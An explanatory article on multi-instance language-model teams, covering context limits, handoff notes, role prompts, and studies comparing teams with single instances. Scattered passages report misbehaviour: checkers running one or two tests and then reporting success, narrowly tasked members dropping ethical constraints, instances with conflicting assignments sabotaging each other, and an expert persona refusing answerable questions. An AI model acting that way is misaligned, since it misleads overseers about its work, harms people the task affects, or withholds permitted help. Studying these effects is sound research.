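# Teams of differently prompted instances of one language model: messages, notes and limited memory

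## What these setups are and what an instance can remember

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its makers train it on a very large body of writing, which produces a set of numbers, called weights, that do not change when people use the model. An operator can run several instances of the same model at once, give each its own instructions, and pass text between them. Companies and researchers build such teams for work that is too long or too varied for a single instance, especially large software projects. Because the instances share the same weights, they differ only because of chance and the text each one receives. None of them remembers an earlier run unless something recorded it in writing.

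Each running copy of a model is an *instance*. The text an instance can see at a given moment is its *context*. Models read and write in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and every model has a limit on how many tokens its context can hold. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rule of 75 English words to 100 tokens.

### One call to a model

A program uses a model by sending it a request that contains standing instructions, the conversation so far and any new input. The model reads the request, produces a reply token by token, and stops. Nothing from the exchange stays in the weights. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a manual for programmers who work with the company's Claude models, calls this stateless because, by default, the program sends the whole conversation again with every request. In the manual's examples, the first request, a greeting, is 12 tokens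 long. The second is 30 because it contains the greeting and Claude's reply as well as the follow-up question.

Claude seems to remember a conversation because it reads the earlier messages in the request. Programmers can write Claude's earlier replies themselves, and the request has the same form as if Claude had written them. The model has no separate record to check the history against.

OpenAI likewise describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", although both companies will also store a conversation on their own servers. The programmer then doesn't have to send the transcript, but the model still has to read it, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input. With caching, the provider can reuse earlier computation when a request opens with exactly the same text as a previous one, which makes the call cheaper. The cached text still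 takes up as much of the context as any other text, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

An instance draws on its weights and its context. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model learned from in training. Every instance has the grammar of Python in its weights, but it knows that a particular accounts office wants dates written day first only if its context includes that preference.

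Current Claude models accept a context of up to a million tokens. Instructions, tool descriptions, opened files and the model's own replies all use up that space. Accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, even before it is full, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

### From single calls to a session

A model cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The *harness*, the program around the model, does this. It also starts instances, supplies their prompts and tools, and carries their messages. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding software. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the tools, the permissions that apply, the folder in use and, at the end, the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file. If it requests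 a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again with the longer prompt. One task can take hundreds of these rounds.

A *session* is one continuous run of an instance, from an empty context to its end. During the session the instance seems to remember what it did an hour ago, because the harness keeps feeding the record back. When the session closes, in the words of the workshop announcement Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), the agent "loses everything it learned". (The word has a second use. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* a session is the stored log of events, which outlives any context. A harness can fetch stretches of that log, but the model sees only the stretches it fetches.)

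A long task may fill the context before the work is done. One remedy is *compaction*, which replaces the context with a summary so that the session can continue. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the model in Claude Code, the company's coding program, summarises its history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Any detail the summary leaves out is gone from the context, even if it later turns out to matter.

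The other remedy is to end the session and start a new one with an empty context and a *handoff note* that describes the state of the work. Anthropic found that the better choice depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when, by its own estimate, it was nearing its context limit. Compaction did not stop this, so Anthropic's engineers used fresh starts. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, and it ran for hours with compaction alone.

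### Prompts, messages and notes

If instances of one model differ only through their contexts, a designer can shape them only through text. The first piece of that text is the *role prompt*, the standing instructions that give an instance its name, character or job. The harness puts it at the start of every request, so the instance reads it afresh at each call. Role prompts make instances differ deliberately, but even two instances with identical prompts would diverge a little, because models choose their words partly at random. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at the setting with the least randomness.

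Instances with separate contexts cannot see each other's work. One can send another a *message* while both are running, which is text that the harness places in the recipient's context. The recipient gets only that text, not the files the sender read or the alternatives it rejected. Anthropic reports that a helper instance may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

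Messages do not help once a session has closed. To keep information after that, the team needs *notes*, which are text saved outside the context to be read later. It usually also needs a *shared store* for them, which can be files, a database or a board that several instances can read and write. AAIF's *Agent memory* defines memory as information that persists beyond a single model call "and can be made available" later. The second condition matters as much as the first, because the team cannot use a saved note that no instance opens.

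*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) studied an extreme case of this, in which teams of three instances kept no context from one turn to the next. Each turn, an instance received a one-line description of itself as a curious and creative agent, a cycle number, the words "Continue your work", an inbox and a shared store. The instances began by checking what was there, though Gemini models read their inbox only about a quarter of the time. Some tried to open entries whose names they had guessed, such as "current_task". Text in the store became garbled as it aged, and the harness deleted it after about 16 cycles.

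Themes in the teams' writing nevertheless lasted longer than any single stored text. Jones and Hauert attribute this to instances that kept reading, reinterpreting and rewriting what they found. The experiment is good evidence that notes can preserve themes even when instances forget everything. It mixed models from different companies and gave every instance the same prompt, so it provides no evidence about role prompts.

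### Two neighbouring designs

A team can also consist of different models, say one from Anthropic and one from Google. Its members have different weights, so they have learned different things and tend to make different mistakes. Results from mixed teams may not hold for copies of one model, because role prompts can give the copies different jobs but not different training.

The other similar setup is a single instance that plays several characters in one context. The planner's and the builder's lines are in the same text, so every character has access to everything the others wrote and no message can get lost. This is one reason to use a single instance.

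The line between one agent and several is disputed. Goldberg (2024), in *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?*, argues that it depends on private state that persists between calls, not on different prompts, tools, personas or models, and that the agents may be copies of one another. For example, an instance that reviews code is a second agent if it keeps its own history between calls and the coder cannot see that history. An instance that starts each time with no trace of its earlier comments is only a function that the programmer calls.

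By this test, a team of differently prompted instances qualifies during a session, because each instance has its own growing context. The case is weaker between sessions, because only the notes persist, and if every instance can read all of them, no instance keeps a private memory. On a strict reading, the team then restarts as one system with several roles and a shared file.

### Earlier systems

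Programs cooperated through shared data long before language models existed. In the 1970s Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system at Carnegie Mellon University, had separate modules for sounds, words and phrases, which wrote their guesses on a common "blackboard" and reacted to one another's. Linda, which David Gelernter and colleagues developed at Yale in the 1980s, gave ordinary programs a shared "tuple space". One process could put a record in and another could take out any record that matched a pattern, even if the two ran at different times and did not have each other's address. Biologists call coordination through traces left in a shared place "stigmergy".

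Four systems from 2023 brought language models into this history, and Jones and Hauert use them as points of contrast. Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues, gave characters with prewritten personas a structured memory that let them retrieve events, reflect on them and plan. CAMEL, by Li and colleagues, had agents with assigned roles work by talking to each other. MetaGPT, by Hong and colleagues, added standard operating procedures to constrain what each role did. MemGPT, by Packer and colleagues, used a memory hierarchy modeled on an operating system's to manage a limited context.

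### The Planner, the Builder and the Checker

Anthropic has since built a team much like the example used from here on. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator clicked through the result and graded it. In the first version, all three ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and they communicated by writing files for each other. However, they worked in one continuous session with compaction, so they never had to restart from notes alone.

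The example adds that difficulty. Three instances of one model, a Planner, a Builder and a Checker, must convert 12 old shell scripts to Python over four sessions. Each instance has a context of 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words). At most 2,000 tokens of notes (about 1,500 words) carry over from one session to the next. The context is a fiftieth of what current Claude models allow, which keeps the numbers small. A larger project would reach the same limits later.

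Suppose the second session has just begun. The Planner's role prompt opens with "You are the Planner. Choose the next script and tell the Builder what to do with it." The tool descriptions come next, followed by the note from session one, which includes these lines: "Scripts 1–3 converted and checked. Dates stay day first, the accounts office depends on it. Next: script 4." The harness adds an instruction to continue. The Planner then writes to the Builder: "Convert script 4 to Python. Treat dates as in the first three scripts."

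The table shows the exchange call by call, with invented but plausible sizes in tokens. It leaves out any hidden reasoning, which would also take up space.

| Call | Text in the context, in order | Total | Text produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, first | Planner's role prompt (300), tool descriptions (500), note from session one (400), instruction to continue (20) | 1,220 | Message to the Builder (40) |
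| Builder, first | Builder's role prompt (300), tool descriptions (500), Planner's message (40) | 840 | Request to open script 4 (30) |
| Builder, second | Everything from its first call (870), text of script 4 (2,500) | 3,370 | Python version, saved to a shared file (2,800) |
| Builder, third | Everything from its second call (6,170), confirmation of the save (20) | 6,190 | Message to the Checker: "Script 4 is ready." (30) |
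| Checker, first | Checker's role prompt (300), tool descriptions (500), Builder's message (30) | 830 | Request to open both versions (30) |
| Checker, second | Everything from its first call (860), script 4 (2,500), Python version (2,800) | 6,160 | Verdict |

The current Builder instance has never seen the first three scripts. An earlier instance with the same name, role prompt and weights converted them in session one, but that context no longer exists. Only the Planner's context contains the line about the accounts office. If the old script 4 takes its date order from the settings of the machine it runs on, the Builder can't tell the order from the script's text and has to guess or look elsewhere. The Checker also lacks that line when it compares the two versions, so it may approve a wrong guess.

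The Builder can open a finished script to see how it treats dates, but doing so uses nearly all of its remaining context. Each script in a session adds 5,420 tokens, so three scripts and the 800 tokens of fixed text take up 17,060 of the 20,000 available. A fourth would exceed the limit, so the job takes four sessions. Opening a finished script adds another 2,830 tokens and leaves 110, too few for even one correction. The Planner could have copied the date rule into its message in about ten tokens.

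At the end of the session the three contexts disappear, and the handoff note has to replace them. The note's limit stays at 2,000 tokens even as the team finishes more scripts. By the start of the fourth session the team has finished nine, so an even split allows about 220 tokens, or some 165 words, for each, with nothing left for the three still to come.

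## Deciding between one instance and several

A single instance that read the handoff note and converted script 4 itself would have had the date rule that the Builder lacked. Dividing work among instances loses information in this way, so a team is worth using only if its benefits make up for the loss.

Speed is the most obvious gain, since 12 independent scripts can go to 12 instances at once. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which running tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But teams often take longer than a single instance because they do much more computing in total, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for programmers. A team can run five searches at once faster than a single instance can run them in a row, but the single instance might have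 stopped after two.

A second instance can also keep clutter out of the first one's context. Anthropic's example is a support agent that has to look up a customer's order while it diagnoses a fault. The order history is over 2,000 tokens long, and almost none of it bears on the fault. A helper can read the history and return the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. A separate instance can also check the first one's work without starting from the first one's reasons for thinking it correct.

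A single instance loses no information in handoffs and costs less to run. In Anthropic's tests, teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because they duplicated context, sent messages and wrote summaries. Errors are also easier to fix with a single instance. If it gets a date wrong, its owner reads one transcript and changes one prompt, whereas in a team the error may come from something the Planner left out or the Checker failed to test. Anthropic has seen developers spend months building elaborate teams, only to find that a better prompt for a single agent worked as well.

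### One program with several prompts

Goldberg's test, that an agent needs private state which lasts between calls, raises doubt about whether some teams contain more than one agent. For example, a program that teaches people about a topic might use one prompt to fetch documents, another to discard the irrelevant ones and a third to summarise the rest. A programmer can describe this as three agents or as one agent with three tools, and the program does the same thing either way. Goldberg considers it one program with several modes. Separate prompts may still be useful, because models cope badly with long instructions that have many aims and many tools. But Goldberg thinks merging the modes can give a stronger system, since people who take on part of a job may not see the whole of it.

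Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, tested this by running all the roles in one conversation. At each role's turn, the harness added that role's prompt to the end of the conversation. A search program had designed the workflows for separate calls to a model, in this case GPT-4o mini, which is small and now old.

On a set of programming problems, one such workflow scored 90.1% with separate calls and 91.1% in a single conversation. On questions that require facts from several documents, it scored 72.1 with separate calls and 68.4 in a single conversation. Assuming ideal caching, the estimated cost on those questions was $1.44 for the separate calls and $0.53 for the single conversation.

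Xu and colleagues also prove that the two arrangements produce the same record if tools behave predictably and the model's random choices are the same. The proof assumes that every role sees the same history, so it does not cover a Builder that sees only a 40-token message from the Planner. The result therefore supports Goldberg for teams that share all their text, but it does not settle whether keeping the text separate has any benefit.

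### What separate contexts change

In theory, passing messages can only lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write Y for the correct answer, C for everything a single instance can see, and M for the messages that a team passes on. The team derives its messages from C, so they cannot carry more information about the answer than C does:

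I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the amount of information C carries about Y. A single instance could write the same messages for itself and apply whatever method the team uses to get an answer from them, so an ideal single instance never does worse than the team.

Tran and Kiela allow for context rot by replacing C with the part of it that the model actually uses. The inequality need not hold for that part, so a team with good summaries may do better than one instance with the full text.

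Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, measured the trade-off directly. They compared two systems with the same model, the same subtasks and roles, and the same limit on the total number of steps. One kept everything in a single context. In the other, each worker had its own context and received only a short message from the worker before it. In Tran and Kiela's letters, with C for the earlier worker's context and M for its message, the gain from separation is

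gain = H(C | M) − βΔ

H(C | M) is the amount of information in the context that the message leaves out, and Δ is the part of that information that the next worker needed. The weight β is larger for more capable models, because clutter harms their performance less and they can make more use of the details.

In ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, one worker finds an object and another uses it, so the message only has to give the object's location. Separate contexts raised the success rate by 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of three models, by 16 for GPT-4o mini and by 2 for Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest. In travel planning, separation improved results on hard constraints that cover a whole trip by 2 and 16 points for the two weaker models, but lowered them by 23 for the strongest. Separation also lowered all three models' results in a set of office tasks where later steps depend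 on exact identifiers and timestamps.

The gains in ALFWorld, however, were measured against a single context that had to follow the team's division into subtasks. When Qwen3.5-27B could play in its own way in a single context, it succeeded 90.3% of the time, slightly more often than the team (89.5%). For that model, separate contexts mostly offset the harm done by the imposed division. The team did help the weakest model, raising its success rate from 36.6% to 54.5%. Today's leading models are far stronger than any of the three. If stronger models continue to benefit less, today's leading models have little to gain from separate contexts on work that fits comfortably into one.

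### Comparisons and their budgets

A team may do better than a single instance only because it uses more tokens. Epoch AI reports that Claude Research outscored a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's own test but used 3.75 times as many tokens.

Tran and Kiela controlled for this most strictly, by giving the single instance and the teams the same allowance of thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. One of their five team designs used differently prompted copies of one model: two solvers, a fact extractor, a skeptic, and an aggregator that combined their outputs. The tasks were questions that require several linked facts. With 500 thinking tokens, the single instance averaged 39.0% correct, the team with roles 36.5%, and a pair of debaters, the best of the teams, 38.0%. The teams did better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. However,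 the questions were short and no information had to be kept between sessions, so the experiment did not test the long contexts in which a team should compare best with a single instance.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of a model, a set of tasks and either a single instance or one of four team designs. In the independent design, the instances worked alone and the harness combined their outputs. In the centralized design, an orchestrator directed the other instances. In the decentralized design, the instances debated, and the hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between instances. The teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single instance, although Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, because they matched the maximum number of rounds.

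The table gives the single instance's average success rate and the relative change with the best and the worst team design.

| Tasks | One instance | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
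| Bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis divides naturally among instances, because one can read company filings while another follows the news. In crafting, which does not divide naturally, a single instance looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. The teams turned the lookup and an unnecessary inventory check into separate jobs and used their budget on messages about those jobs.

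Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that adding instances stops helping once a single instance succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. Their averages fit this rule only loosely. A single instance scored well above 45% on the office tasks, yet debate still improved results slightly. An orchestrator lowered results by a fifth on the command-line tasks, where a single instance scored below 45%. The software bugs are the tasks most similar to the 12 scripts, and every team design did worse on them than one instance despite using more tokens. That result rests on only 20 problems for each combination of model and design.

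Dividing up a review also has drawbacks. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) had one instance check credit memos against six requirements, then gave two requirements each to three instances of the same model, with no role prompts. For the three of four models that had missed some defects when working alone, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects that came with a plausible explanation. But the team raised more false alarms with all four models and used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens as the single instance.

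Some of the false alarms resemble the case of the lost date rule. One instance, which checked that the memo's income figures were consistent, flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance. It had never seen the requirement that covered that sentence. When Liu showed each instance the requirements that the others were checking, the two Claude models raised fewer false alarms. With both models, running the single reviewer three times and accepting every flag still balanced misses against false alarms better than the team did. This took as many calls as the team but more tokens, three times as many as a single review.

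The largest raw advantage for a team comes from a search for software flaws reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic ran 45 instances of Claude Mythos Preview on 15 open-source projects, with identical prompts and a shared forum. The instances reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter decided which flaws were new and valid. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while instances working independently found 21 using 6.5 million.

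The two methods had unequal budgets. The forum group used roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw, against 310,000 for the independent instances, but it could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. About half of its flaws lay outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent instances to search. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the methods complemented each other. The group's members also built tools and specialised without any role prompts. The experiment compares two ways of running many instances, so we can't tell from it how one long-running instance would have done.

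Instances hunting for bugs do not depend much on each other's work, and results are worse on tasks where instances do. Anthropic also split the facts needed for a decision, such as whom to hire, among four instances and let them discuss the decision before voting. A single instance with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36%.

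Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each instance served a different user with a single coordinator instance that served all the users. The team members ran on the same model but had different goals and competed for something scarce, so a team with one common goal should have less trouble. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for computing jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that could not. Many members of large teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

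The budgets were unequal here too, but the team had the larger one. One run of the benchmark's 74 scenarios used 5.4 billion tokens across all arrangements, of which the messaging team used about 3.4 billion.

Some of the gap came from poor instructions. When Paliskara and colleagues told the instances in a simulated clinic to insist on same-day bookings for urgent patients and to act on information from any caller, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. A coordinator without those instructions succeeded 84.3% of the time. Timing also contributed to the gap. For group orders and bookings, someone had almost always sent the crucial request to the instance that completed the order, but the request was in that instance's context in only 47 to 67% of cases. When the harness blocked the order until the instance had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 team's earlier failures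 succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% without the block.

Better results can also come with ethical problems that success rates do not measure. Researchers at Anthropic built an AI consultancy and an AI software team whose members, much like those of the teams discussed here, had different roles, exchanged messages and worked toward a common goal. The teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's. Members with a narrow part of the job tended to drop ethical constraints that applied to the whole job.

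### Anthropic's advice

Anthropic recommends starting with a single agent. Its guide to building teams gives three reasons to add more: irrelevant material is making the first agent worse, the work can run in parallel, or the jobs need different tools or conflicting instructions. An agent with more than 15 or 20 tools may benefit from being split, although a tool that searches for other tools is worth trying first.

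The same guide advises against dividing work by type. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the context. In one experiment, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic gives no figures for this experiment, but the team was worryingly similar to the Planner, the Builder and the Checker.

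Checking is the exception, provided the checker can test the finished product without information about how it was made. Such checkers tend to run one or two tests and report success, so Anthropic tells them to run the complete test suite. Lead models such as Claude Opus 4.5 are increasingly able to judge their helpers' work themselves, so the main loop can sometimes handle checking too. A separate checker is still worthwhile if the lead model is weaker, the tests need special tools, or the owner wants a fixed checkpoint.

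Team size is a separate decision. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams that build web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the teams grew. Token use doesn't show whether eight agents build a better application than one.

### The choice for the 12 scripts

The choice depends on whether the work can be split, whether someone can check the results, and whether each part needs the details of the others. One instance should handle work that has to proceed step by step, and also work that nobody can check, because more instances then only add places for an error to start. Parts that need each other's details should go to the same instance, but if they need only a few common rules, they can go to separate instances with those rules in every prompt.

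The 12 scripts split well by file, as long as none of them calls another. Splitting the work into planning and building works badly, because a separate Planner saves no tokens and the date rule gets lost. A single instance doing both jobs would start with 1,220 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and notes, and each script would add 5,350. Three scripts would bring it to 17,270 of its 20,000 tokens, so it could finish as many scripts per session as the Builder did, with the date rule in view throughout. It would read 11,540 tokens across all its calls for the first script, compared with 11,620 for the Planner and Builder together.

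The results are easy to check, because a new instance can run the old and new versions on the same files and compare the output. In the example, the Checker's calls read another 6,990 tokens for the first script, which seems reasonable for a test by an instance that did not write the code. But the Checker needs the date rule too, because two versions that produce the same output on the test machine may still produce different output on the accounts office's computers.

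Work on each script depends on the others mostly for a handful of rules like this one, which fit in the 400-token note from the first session. Three instances can therefore work on the remaining nine scripts at the same time, taking three each and starting from that note. The job then takes two rounds instead of four, and no later note has to cover nine finished scripts. The drawback is that the instances can't see each other's discoveries. If one learns from script 7 that the office also needs amounts in a particular format, the others won't know unless it sends them a message.

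If some of the scripts call each other, one instance should convert those together. A Planner becomes useful when there are so many of these calls that someone has to work out the order of conversion. The Planner then has to copy the common rules into every message it sends.

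## Writing role prompts that make the instances differ

The operator makes the Planner, the Builder and the Checker differ mainly through their role prompts. A role prompt can assign a character or a job, or give private information, and designers often mix all three in one paragraph.

A character is a manner or an identity, such as "You are a meticulous senior engineer", and mostly changes how the instance writes. A job is a task, with the tools and permissions for doing it. A job changes what the instance does, particularly if the harness enforces it. For example, a Checker without an editing tool cannot rewrite the Builder's code. Private information is anything one instance has and the others lack. It changes what the instance can take into account, as the Builder's missing date rule showed.

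### Characters and accuracy

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested giving a model an expert identity, with lines like "You are a world-class Python developer." Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested whether this makes answers more accurate. They asked six models 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, each 25 times per prompt. No expert identity reliably improved any model's accuracy on the PhD-level questions. On the other 300, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved.

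Expert identities could also do harm. When given an identity from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in more than 10 of the 25 attempts on average, usually citing a lack of expertise. It had lost no knowledge, since its weights were unchanged. A Builder labeled a Python expert might likewise refuse a question about shell scripts.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that personas can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't refuse to answer. On a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. But a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that personas strengthen what a model learned late in training, such as tone, format and refusals,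 but interfere with recalling facts.

Overall scores can hide such trade-offs. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without expert roles, and had another model grade the answers. The best method of choosing a role raised the grade for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5 and lowered the grade for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, while the average grade hardly changed. Roles improved answers to requests for advice and worsened answers to requests for an explanation.

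Adding irrelevant details to a persona is also risky. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that they could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. All these tests used single instances and mostly older models, so the size of the effects may be different now, but the results give no reason to write a biography for the Builder.

A character may be more useful for Checker. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* gives the example of a compliance officer and a sales executive, who would flag different risks. The operator can get the same effect more directly by listing the risks, which fits Basil and colleagues' advice to work on the task instructions.

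### Characters and variety

Even if a persona doesn't make any one instance more accurate, giving the instances different personas might lead them to make different errors, some of which a vote would correct. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested this with teams of 2 to 16 instances of three small models, varying the personas and the models separately.

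They also measured how different the replies were. A program turns each reply into a vector, so that similar texts point in similar directions, and computes the cosine of the angle between every pair. It arranges the cosines in a matrix and divides the matrix by the number of replies. If the eigenvalues of the result are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective number of different replies is

K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ

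K* ranges from 1, when all the replies are the same, to the number of replies, when they have nothing in common. Two replies with a cosine similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, so they count as about 1.22 replies.

The table shows the voting results. The first column of figures gives the highest average accuracy across seven tests at any team size, and the other two columns cover one of those tests, a set of school science questions.

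| Team | Best average accuracy | K*, science questions | Accuracy, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas made the science replies more varied than different models did, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models. The instances presumably worded their reasoning differently but still got the same questions wrong. Personas did help when combined with different models, but a team built from one model cannot use that combination. The experiment did not vary the instances' tools or information.

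### Prompts for the three instances

The prompts for the 12 scripts therefore do not need personas. The table shows the prompts' main lines for a version of the project in which the scripts call each other and a Planner is worth having.

| Instance | Line in the role prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | "You are the Planner. Choose the next script and tell the Builder what to do with it." | Gives the instance a name for messages and a task |
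| Planner | "Copy every rule from the handoff note into your message." | Passes on what the Builder cannot see |
| Planner | "Do not write Python yourself." | Sets a limit, which the harness enforces by withholding the editing tool |
| Builder | "You are the Builder. Convert the script that the Planner names and save it in the shared folder." | Sets the task and the place for the result |
| Builder | "If a rule seems to be missing, ask the Planner before you write code." | Replaces a guess with a question |
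| Checker | "You are the Checker. Run both versions on every test file and list each difference." | Sets a task whose result others can verify |
| Checker | "Only you can open the test files." | Announces private information, so that the Builder cannot fit its code to the tests |
| Checker | "Write your verdict before you read the Builder's explanation." | Keeps the Builder's reasons out of the first judgement |
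| All | "Dates stay day first. The accounts office depends on it." | Gives every instance the common rule |
| All | "Begin each message by stating your role." | Helps the instance keep to its role in a long exchange |

The operator already knows the date rule, so it can go in every prompt. The Planner's second line is for rules that the team discovers later. The line about the test files is true only if the harness blocks the Builder from that folder. The jobs also have to be compatible, because Anthropic found that instances with contradictory assignments may sabotage each other.

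### How alike the instances remain

Differences in wording matter because copies of one model are very much alike without them. In the study that included the search for software flaws, Anthropic started 30 instances at the same moment and asked them to build a game together. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop".

The instances also made similar choices in creative work. In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject, several instances in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each instance in a group to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the instances could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar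 failures.

Identical choices can help instances meet at the same file without communicating, but they are a problem when the instances compete for something scarce. Anthropic had instances manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The instances quickly set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One instance doing this would have been a nuisance, but a whole group doing it made the system nearly useless. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

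The instances in these cases had the same or very similar prompts, so the cases show how much similarity there is to reduce with role prompts. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because their contexts will differ.

### The fantasy game

Anthropic also tested role prompts on a larger version of the game project. Groups of 10 to 80 instances had 12 hours to build an open-world, text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. All instances in a group ran on the same model, and Anthropic repeated the experiment with five models. Each instance had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository.

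There were three prompts. The basic one asked the instances to form teams and work together. The second prescribed the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, one instance was the chief executive and the others had to take assignments from it.

The choice of prompt made little difference. With all three prompts, the result was bad games that didn't run at human speed, had incomprehensible interfaces and were very hard to learn.

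The choice of model made a large difference to how the instances worked together. Anthropic counted how many pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) the group merged. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of the code in an instance's files that other instances had written, giving more weight to the files the instance had contributed to most. An instance that works only on its own files scores 0, and one that wrote half of every file it touched scores 0.5.

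Groups of 80 instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the instances then abandoned them. The proportion they merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each instance kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high proportion of its changes while its instances shared a relatively large amount of code, though that amount was still low in absolute terms.

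The result suggests that job titles make little difference. It is weaker evidence about the kind of prompt in the table above, because Anthropic prescribed teams and a chain of command but gave every instance the same machine, forum and code. Anthropic also published the two measures only as averages over the three prompts, which could hide small effects of the prompts.

### Convergence through discussion

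Instances with different roles can also become more alike as they work. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams in which every member was a separate instance of one model with its own persona and objective. In one team, a generator wrote code and four reviewers scored its readiness for use, one focusing on security, one on efficiency, one on correctness and one on readability. After each of five rounds, the generator revised the code in response to their comments.

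In most settings, the variance of the reviewers' scores fell by about half or more over the rounds. The team reduced security flaws overall by up to 50%, but some types of flaw, including unsafe redirects to other websites, became more common in the code that the reviewers considered ready. The generator kept producing these flaws, and the reviewers grew more confident and stopped objecting.

A bad judgement could spread in the same way. Ganesh and colleagues had a team assess job applicants and gave one evaluator a biased prompt for two rounds. The other evaluators adopted the bias and kept it after that prompt was gone.

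Using different models did not remove these failures. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because they measured accuracy on test questions, while Ganesh and colleagues looked for particular failures that lasted through repeated rounds. A mixed team can get more answers right and still have weaknesses in common.

Some convergence might happen without any discussion, because each instance keeps reading its own earlier replies. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) separates this effect from that of discussion. It compares groups of 25 instances of one small model, each with its own persona, that discussed contested topics for ten rounds with the same instances run alone, seeing only their own replies. The groups lost more of their variety than the solo instances did, and their opinions grew more extreme. In 53 runs, every instance that held an opinion ended on the same side.

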